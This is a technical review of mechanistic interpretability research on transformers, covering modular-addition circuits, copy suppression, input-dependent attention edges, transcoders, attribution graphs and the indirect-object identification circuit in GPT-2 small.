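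Expansion still works on either side of the MLP neurons. The algebra that gives the logits of a one-layer model also gives the weights from tokens to a neuron's sum before the nonlinearity. After the last MLP block, each neuron's effect on the logits is again a product of matrices. To connect the two sides, Elhage and colleagues would have had to find out what the neurons represent, as Olah and colleagues did for InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues had little success, except with some neurons, about 5% of the way through a model, that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

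The equations also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it. Most of this operation can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The exception is the division by the spread of the stream's values, which differs between inputs. This division scales all the paths through one normalisation by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. For example, if two paths contribute 4 and 2 and the spread is 2, the layer receives 2 and 1. Paths that go through different normalisations are harder to compare.

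Two later studies tried to explain what a transformer with MLP blocks, or a single head in one, does on every input. Both start from the weights but also need other evidence.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the sum wraps round to 0 after 112. The model has 4 heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and no layer normalisation. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so an explanation can cover all of them.

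The model learned to treat numbers as angles and addition as rotation. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and do the same for the sine.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.
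4. The model adds up the scores for five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but one frequency alone would not separate the answers well. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14 and −0.99 with k = 35.

The weights give strong evidence for steps 1 and 3. When Nanda and colleagues decomposed the embedding matrix into waves, only six frequencies had a significant size, and the later parts of the model use five of them. The virtual weights from neurons to logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

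Step 2 goes through a nonlinearity, and the evidence for it comes from activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Along the ten directions that the output weights read, the predicted sines and cosines of a+b explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The researchers identified the multiplication from these activations rather than deriving it from the neurons' input weights.

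Ablations confirmed the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those frequencies lowered it by 70%. The sum in step 4 explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs. A version of the model that outputs only this sum has a lower loss than the original, so the remaining 5% seems to be noise and not a second method of adding.

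The explanation is specific to this trained model. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task. The explanation also depends on looking for waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines models trained on modular multiplication, whose weights seemed to use every frequency and looked much harder to interpret. The paper rewrites each number as a power of a fixed base, so that multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2×6 becomes 3⁵, which is 5. Analysed in terms of the exponents, the weights use only a few frequencies and the model performs the same kind of addition.

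### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what one attention head in GPT-2 small, L10H7, does across ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Wang and colleagues had already noticed that this head lowered the logit of the correct name in their sentences. McDougall and colleagues argue that it does so because the name appears in the sentence and earlier heads are already predicting it.

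McDougall and colleagues tested this on the head's two matrices. In GPT-2 small, later heads rely less on a token's embedding than on the first MLP block's output for that token. They therefore ran each token in the vocabulary through that block on its own and used the output in place of the embedding. This removes one nonlinearity as an obstacle, because the output depends only on the token.

In the full OV matrix, for 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts that same token among the ten whose logits fall most. The QK matrix was tested by setting the query to the direction in the stream that predicts a given token. For 95.72% of tokens, the source token with the highest score in the whole vocabulary was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token that was present instead of one that the model was predicting. This is evidence against the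 head simply matching identical tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

These tests use idealised inputs with one token at a time. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

To measure how much of the head they had explained, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. From each source token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The predictions moved 23.1% as far as they did when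 the researchers replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average, so the researchers count 76.9% of the effect as explained.

The share depends on the measure and on how much of the head the ablation replaces:

| What the researchers kept or measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Copy suppression, by KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Copy suppression, by average change in loss | 82% |
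| Copy suppression, by average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction alone, by KL divergence | 25% |
| The same with related words and fitted corrections for each token, by KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is lower than the 82% because increases and decreases in loss no longer cancel out. L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and copy suppression accounts less well for the cases where its effect is small. The headline figure also needs a baseline because the same ablation "explains" more than 50% of many other heads in the last three layers, though none as much as L10H7.

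The weights explain what the head writes better than they explain where it attends. The ablation that gave the 76.9% figure keeps the model's own attention shares for the tokens it retains. When McDougall and colleagues instead computed attention from the predicted token's direction, as their reading of the QK matrix suggests, the figure fell to 25%. Another part of the query, orthogonal to that direction, also affects where the head attends, and they don't know what it represents.

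## Why attention has no fixed edge between features at different positions

McDougall and colleagues explained much more of L10H7's effect when they took its attention shares from the running model than when they calculated them from the weights. The weight-based definition of a circuit has a similar problem with every attention head. Only heads move information between positions, so the connection between features at different positions always includes an attention share, which the model computes anew for each input.

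The problem can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. In a weight-based circuit, each edge has a weight that is the same for every input.
2. The strength of an edge through an attention head is the head's attention share multiplied by a fixed OV weight.
3. The attention share depends on the rest of the input.

It follows that an edge through an attention head has no fixed weight.

For example, suppose feature S is active at an early position and feature T is at a later one. The OV weight from S to T is 2.0, so if the head attends entirely to S's position, each unit of S adds 2.0 to T's sum. S has an activation of 1. At first the head can attend to only two tokens, and then a third appears in the text.

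| | Score | Share with two tokens | Share with three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token where S is active | 3 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Another token | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| New token | 5 | – | 0.88 |
| **S's contribution to T** | | **1.9** | **0.24** |

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two tokens, S's share is 20.1/(20.1 + 1) = 0.95. The new token adds 148.4 to the total, which reduces S's share to 0.12. S's contribution falls by almost 90%, although S is as active as before and the model's weights haven't changed. The new token can be unrelated to S and T.

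### Are the premises true?

The requirement of a fixed weight comes from the glossary by Olah and colleagues, in which each edge in a convolutional layer has one weight for each relative position. An attention head could also meet this requirement. Elhage and colleagues show that any convolution can be rewritten as a sum of attention heads, each always attending to one relative position. If a head always gave its full attention to the previous token, its OV weights would be fixed edges from one position to the left.

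The argument therefore doesn't apply to purely positional heads. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that are close to purely positional, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. But a head that attends to the previous verb has no fixed offset, because the verb may be two words back in one sentence and nine in another.

The formula for an edge's strength is exact for a single head, apart from layer normalisation. However, several heads in a layer can connect the same two features, and so can chains of heads in successive layers. With 12 heads per layer and two attention layers between the features, a signal can take 168 routes that use at least one head. With five layers, it can take 371,292. A chain's strength includes the attention share of every head in it, so the total connection between two features may depend on many shares.

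Two features at the same position also have a direct route through the residual stream, and that route has a fixed weight. The problem is most severe for features at different positions because they have no such route.

The input affects attention in two ways. First, as in the example, adding a token reduces the attention on the others without changing their scores. Second, after the first layer, the scores themselves depend on context. An induction head's key at "Bond" contains information about the token before it, so replacing "James" with another name changes the score of "Bond".

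### The QK matrix is fixed too

A defender of weight-based circuits can reply that W_QK is just as fixed as W_OV. On this view, attention needs a different kind of edge, a fixed relation between three things instead of two. Elhage and colleagues compare a head in a one-layer model to a function that splits into two factors:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Here a is the source token, b is the current token and c is a possible next token. The QK matrix supplies f₁ and the OV matrix supplies f₂. This description fits the induction circuit well, because its rules for matching and copying are both in the weights.

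But f₁ can't be the attention share, because the share also depends on every other token the head could attend to. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Two scores determine only the ratio between two shares. In the example, the token with S gets about 20 times as much attention as the other old token, both before and after the new token appears. In a first-layer head, the weights fix this ratio for any two source tokens and a given current token (leaving position aside), but not how much attention either source gets.

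The scores are also hard to compare between queries. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 103 and 100 give the same shares of attention as scores of 3 and 0. A token that scores 5 can get nearly all of the attention for one query and under 2% for another where a competing token scores 9. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put the scores on a common scale, so a search for large entries in the QK matrix may find pairs of tokens that hardly affect the model.

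A relation that included all the tokens competing for attention would be fixed, but it would be the formula for the whole head rather than a graph in which one number connects two features.

### ReLUs also make effects depend on the input

Another reply is that vision models have the same problem. In the curve circuit, a weight between two neurons has no effect when either neuron's ReLU outputs 0. Attention might then differ from convolution only in degree.

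In a neuron, the dependence on other inputs occurs at the node, where the ReLU acts on the sum. Each input always adds its weight times its activation to that sum, whatever the other inputs are. If S adds 2 and another input adds −8, the ReLU turns the total into 0, but S has still added 2. In an attention head, the dependence occurs on the edge, because the other tokens change S's attention share and therefore how much S contributes.

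This distinction depends on treating neurons as the nodes. If the nodes are features before and after an MLP block, the block's nonlinear neurons lie on the edges between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that the effect of one such feature on another then varies with the input. Its example is a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Patching on that prompt shows that the Polish surname feature matters there. It does not show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires without activating it.

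Like attention, MLP blocks can make edges depend on the input. Researchers can avoid this in an MLP block by using its neurons as nodes, if they can interpret the neurons. Treating the attention share as a node doesn't help in the same way, because the share multiplies what the head moves instead of adding to a sum.

### Frozen attention

Elhage and colleagues suggest separating the two halves of the problem by freezing attention, which means running the model again with the attention patterns from its first run. They did this in their ablation of value composition. In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, freezing attention makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so every path has a definite strength and the strengths add up to the output.

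In the example, freezing attention gives the edge from S to T a weight of 1.9 with two tokens and 0.24 with three. These numbers are exact for the inputs that produced them, but they may not predict what happens when S changes. Suppose the score of 3 on S's token comes from S, so doubling S's activation raises the score to 6.

| | S's contribution | Frozen prediction if S doubles | Actual value if S doubles |
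|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Three tokens | 0.24 | 0.47 | 2.9 |

With two tokens the prediction is close, because the head was already attending to S. With three tokens the actual value is about six times the prediction, because doubling S makes the head attend to it and the frozen pattern doesn't include that change. Freezing attention lets us see what a head moved, given where it attended, but not why it attended there.

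### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted edges whose fixed part could be separated from the part that varies with the input, even through MLP blocks. They replaced each block with a transcoder, a wider network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained each transcoder to reproduce its block's output, with a penalty for using many units at once. Each unit serves as a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream.

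If an earlier feature has activation z and decoder vector d, and a later feature at the same position has encoder vector e, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is:

z × (d · e)

The activation z depends on the input. The dot product d · e is a virtual weight, and it stays the same for every input once the transcoders are trained. When the contribution passes through an attention head, it has another factor, the attention share A:

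z × A × (e · W_OV d)

The last factor is still fixed, so a researcher can rank a feature's connections through a given head without running the model. The ranking shows what a feature would receive if the head attended to the right position.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 10 and a head in layer 9 were important. The researchers picked the block's transcoder features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. They then used the fixed weights alone to find the early features most strongly connected to them through that head. These responded to two-digit numbers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. But both the head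 and the later features had been identified by running the model on such prompts.

In another test, they tried to work out what a randomly chosen feature detects without seeing any of the text that activates it. One feature received contributions from semicolon features at its own position and, through attention heads, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, such as one that separates two references inside the same brackets. They confirmed this by looking at the examples that activated it most. They used the fixed weights to find which words each feature responds to, and the activations and attention on particular prompts to find which features mattered and where they were.

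A transcoder only approximates the block it replaces, so its fixed weights are not exactly the model's own. Its features do seem interpretable. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The method takes attention patterns as given and doesn't try to explain them.

### Attribution graphs

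Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the same factorisation to draw a graph of a model's computation on one prompt. Their transcoders are "cross-layer", which means that a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers build the graph in four steps:

1. They replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder features.
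2. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output on this prompt.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisions in layer normalisation at their values on this prompt.
4. They calculate an edge from each active feature, input token and error term to each later feature and output logit.

The error terms are necessary because the transcoders are imperfect. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model without them predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. With them, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

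The strength of an edge is the source feature's activation times a weight. A feature's incoming edges add up to its activation before the nonlinearity, much as in the curve detector. However, the weight is the sum of two kinds of direct path:

- Paths through the residual stream have a fixed virtual weight.
- Paths through attention heads have fixed OV weights, but the attention shares on this prompt scale them.

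Ameisen and colleagues also look for "global weights", which would describe how features interact on every prompt. These include large weights between features that never fire together. They also cover only the residual paths, so they leave out how a feature at one position affects a feature at another. The researchers suggest that a global account of attention would need a way to understand what determines where heads attend.

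On some prompts, freezing attention leaves the most important step out of the attribution graph. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model picked "Sally" because it came after "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could seem a step backwards here, since the earlier analysis of induction heads did explain this.

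The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. The correct answer, 1945, is option B, and the graph leads from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The researchers test their graphs by changing features and checking the effects on other features and on the output. But they hold attention patterns fixed in these tests as well, so the tests can't reveal effects that work by changing where a head attends.

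### Explaining the scores through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing half. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error term. Because an attention score is a product of two streams with W_QK between them, it becomes a sum over pairs of features. Suppose a feature at the destination has activation a and direction q, and a feature at the source has activation b and direction k. The pair adds this to the score:

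a × b × (qᵀ W_QK k)

If two features have activations of 2 and 1.5 and the fixed weight between them is 1, the pair adds 3 to the head's score. This is the fixed three-way relation of the earlier reply, with features in place of tokens. If 100 features are active at each position, one head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features.

To find out which heads matter, Kamath and colleagues also divide each edge of the attribution graph among the heads that carry it. They use features from every layer's residual stream, so an edge between adjacent layers can't pass through more than one head in succession. This avoids thousands of possible chains of heads, but without transcoders, the effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

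In the researchers' account, the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt" in two stages. First, some heads attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt", because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to name tokens, especially the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where these later heads computed their attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

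They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which heads with frozen attention can't do.

The choice of where to attend can be the main part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information flows from "banana" to the colour word, and the features at "banana" are not different enough to explain the two answers. What differs is which heads carry the information:

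- "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together. Their output activates a feature for plausible properties.
- "Discordance" heads attend there when the two don't fit. Their output activates a feature for discordant statements.

The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". An account that took the attention patterns as given would leave out the comparison between the colour and the fruit.

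The weights also contain evidence of this comparison. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, as we would expect if concordance heads respond to a match and discordance heads to a mismatch. Computing the eigenvalues requires no prompts, although the researchers needed prompts to find the heads.

Kamath and colleagues explain a head's attention scores, but not the share of attention each token gets. To explain why a head attended to one token, we may also need to know why it didn't attend to the others. Their method gives the scores at every position, but a researcher has to look through them by hand to find the competing tokens that matter.

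### Decomposing the QK matrix

Other researchers look for meaningful directions in the queries and keys directly, without first training a dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. An attention score is high when a query and a key align within these parts.

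Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the singular value decomposition of W_QK. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of separate channels. Channel k has one direction for the destination, u_k, one for the source, v_k, and a fixed strength, σ_k. The score of source x_s for destination x_d is then:

score = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

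The ACC++ method pairs each channel with each earlier component that writes to the stream, and each pair is a possible "signal". The method estimates how much each signal affects the attention share, then removes the most important signals one at a time, recalculating the share after each removal, until the share falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure at earlier heads to trace where the signals came from.

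Measuring a signal's effect on a token's share of attention, rather than on its score, accounts for competition between tokens. Suppose two tokens score 3 and 0, and one signal adds 2 to both scores. Removing the signal leaves scores of 1 and −2, but the first token's share stays at 0.95, so the signal had no effect on attention. If the signal adds 2 only to the first token, removing it leaves scores of 1 and 0 and reduces that token's share to 0.73. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation instead of the softmax. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the newer version reduced the average number of edges from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. Part of this reduction comes from matching components with channels more precisely.

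Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The MLP block in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". That head then moves information about Austin to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph with frozen attention could include the head moving this information, but not the MLP signal making it attend to "Dallas".

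The meaning of the signals is less certain. A language model wrote a description of each signal from examples, and a language model then judged whether the description fitted other examples better than random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues say the test separates signal from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is. ACC++ can also identify an MLP block as the source of a signal, but not what caused the block to produce it.

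### What the argument justifies

The argument succeeds against the 2020 definition as written, except for purely positional heads. In other heads, no single weight between two features at different positions holds for every input. But weights can still explain attention if we allow conditional statements, such as "if this head attends from here to there, each unit of S adds 2.0 to T". The connections in the "greater-than" example are conditional in this way.

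We need an input to replace the condition with a number, and one prompt is enough. An attribution graph needs a prompt and an output to explain, but not a dataset of similar prompts or a metric for how well the model performs a task. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They list not needing a dataset or a metric as an advantage over earlier tools, which required both. By default, the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability.

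The argument also doesn't require ablation. Ameisen and colleagues calculate their edges from weights, activations and attention shares, and change features only afterwards to test the result. ACC++ comes closer to ablation because it calculates how a head's attention would change without a certain signal. It does this for one head at a time, using values from a single run of the model, and doesn't measure how removing the signal would change the output.

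Researchers need another reason to choose a set of prompts, such as wanting to describe more than one input at a time. Averaging over all text won't always achieve this. In the first example, the two attention shares average 0.54, which gives an average contribution of 1.07, far from the individual contributions of 1.9 and 0.24. An average is more informative if the head behaves similarly on all the prompts, which researchers can try to arrange by using sentences that differ only in their names.

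## A circuit as the subgraph that performs a task: indirect-object identification

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small using sentences that differ only in the names they contain. The circuit they found is a claim about how the model handles those sentences, so its definition has to refer to them.

### The definition

Wang and colleagues define a circuit C as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, M, that is responsible for some behaviour. M takes a prompt x and returns logits, M(x). To get the circuit's output, C(x), they run the model on x with every node outside C knocked out. If C(x) still favours "Mary" over "John", the nodes in C are enough to produce the preference.

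The 2020 definition has no counterpart to C(x), so it doesn't specify how to run a curve circuit in isolation. It requires nodes to be features, while Wang and colleagues use components, which are coarser.

In this study, a knockout removes only attention heads, so the embeddings, layer normalisations and MLP blocks all stay in place when the circuit runs. Removing any single MLP block after the first has little effect on performance, but removing all of these blocks together makes the model prefer the wrong name. The circuit therefore relies on MLP blocks whose role is missing from its description.

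Knocking out nodes also leaves every connection between the remaining nodes intact. C(x) would be the same whichever edges the researchers drew between the circuit's attention heads, so the evidence for the edges has to come from other experiments.

More recent definitions often include the edges in the test. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. They test faithfulness by replacing the activations on edges outside the circuit. They define a task by its clean inputs, corrupted inputs, expected outputs and metric. For subject-verb agreement, a clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", with "are" as the expected output and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted input. Changing any of the four parts changes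 the task and may change the circuit.

### The task and the reference sentences

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, which the model has to predict. A simple algorithm is enough: find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Every inserted word is a single token, so token positions match across sentences from the same template. The indirect object is the first name in some sentences and the second in others.

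Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between the correct name and the subject's name was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. Anything that raises the logits of both names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the circuit need not explain how the model predicts that a name should come next.

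To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over reference sentences that have three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but have no single right answer. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. The researchers computed a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

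### Path patching

Knocking out a head measures its total effect, including any effect through later heads. To find individual edges, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures how one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

1. Run the model on a task sentence and on a version with three random names, and save the activations from both runs.
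2. Run the task sentence again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and freeze every other head at its output from the original run. Recalculate the MLP blocks and layer normalisations as usual.
3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would have had.
4. Run the task sentence once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
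5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through a third head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so these edges include more than virtual weights do, which cover only the residual stream. An edge from a head in layer 3 to one in layer 7 includes whatever the four MLP blocks in between do with the first head's output.

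Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a model with two layers, where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ passes its input on unchanged. Its output is:

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

If x is 1, the output is 1 + 2 + (1 + 2) = 6. The last x in the formula belongs to the path that goes through both layers. Changing only that x from 1 to 3 gives 1 + 2 + (1 + 6) = 10, so the change along this path raises the output by 4.

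Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, so the dataset is part of what the circuit explains. They warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset generally doesn't carry over to another.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits, then repeatedly looked for heads that affect the ones they had already found. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit uses each head only at certain positions, and these pairs of a head and a position are 1.1% of all such pairs. In the table, L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

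| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | First "John" |
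| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Final "to" | Varies |

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, give the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average. The more they attend to a name, the more their output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

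The name mover heads seem to copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the same name is among the five highest logits. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head.

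Patching either of the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. They attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. This is the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues later found in L10H7 on ordinary text.

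**S-inhibition heads.** The name movers must have some way of choosing Mary over John. The researchers looked for it in the queries at the final "to", because the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much information about the task. Using path patching, they found four heads that affect these queries. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S stands for the subject, which these heads stop the name movers from copying.

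They do this with two signals. A token signal identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into the original run. Replacing both names with random ones, for example, keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names inverts only the position signal. The logit differences were:

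| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer "John", while inverting only the token signal does not. The position signal seems to encode relative position. Patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two Johns left the logit difference almost unchanged.

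The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from other heads. Path patching to the values of the S-inhibition heads found four such heads, all active at the second "John". Two are duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Patching through the keys of the induction heads then found two previous token heads.

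To check that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The heads behave similarly outside the task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model did, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five strongest induction heads. Induction heads usually promote the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John", though the researchers did not find out how.

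The evidence is weaker for the other three heads in these classes, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9. They affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and the researchers call them "fuzzy" because their attention is less focused. L0H10 did not behave like a duplicate token head on random tokens.

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with new software and found the same three name movers and two negative name movers, with copy scores of 96% to 100%. The connection from the S-inhibition heads was less consistent. Patching the queries of L9H9 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted sentences, and patching those of L10H0 lowered it by 22.8%, but patching those of L9H6 raised it by 4.9%.

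### Backup name movers

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now raising the logit of the correct name, including L10H7, which had lowered it before the knockout.

The researchers chose eight of these heads as "backup name movers", taking those with an effect above 2% that weren't already in another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to "John".

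Later experiments confirm the effect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the three name movers' outputs with averages, the logit difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a change of 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

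These results are consistent with path patching, which ranks the name movers as the most important heads, because the two methods measure different effects. Path patching to the logits measures what a head contributes directly, since it freezes the later heads so they can't compensate. A knockout lets the later heads respond, so it measures how much worse the model does without the head.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

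Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final layer normalisation, which divides each head's contribution by the spread of the residual stream. Suppose the spread is 2 and another head contributes 4, which normalisation reduces to 2. If removing a name mover lowers the spread to 1.6, the other head still contributes 4, but normalisation now reduces it only to 2.5.

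McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads on the sentences about two names to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues also multiplied the name movers' OV matrices by the later heads' QK matrices, and found that a name mover's output makes backup heads attend less to the name it is copying. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

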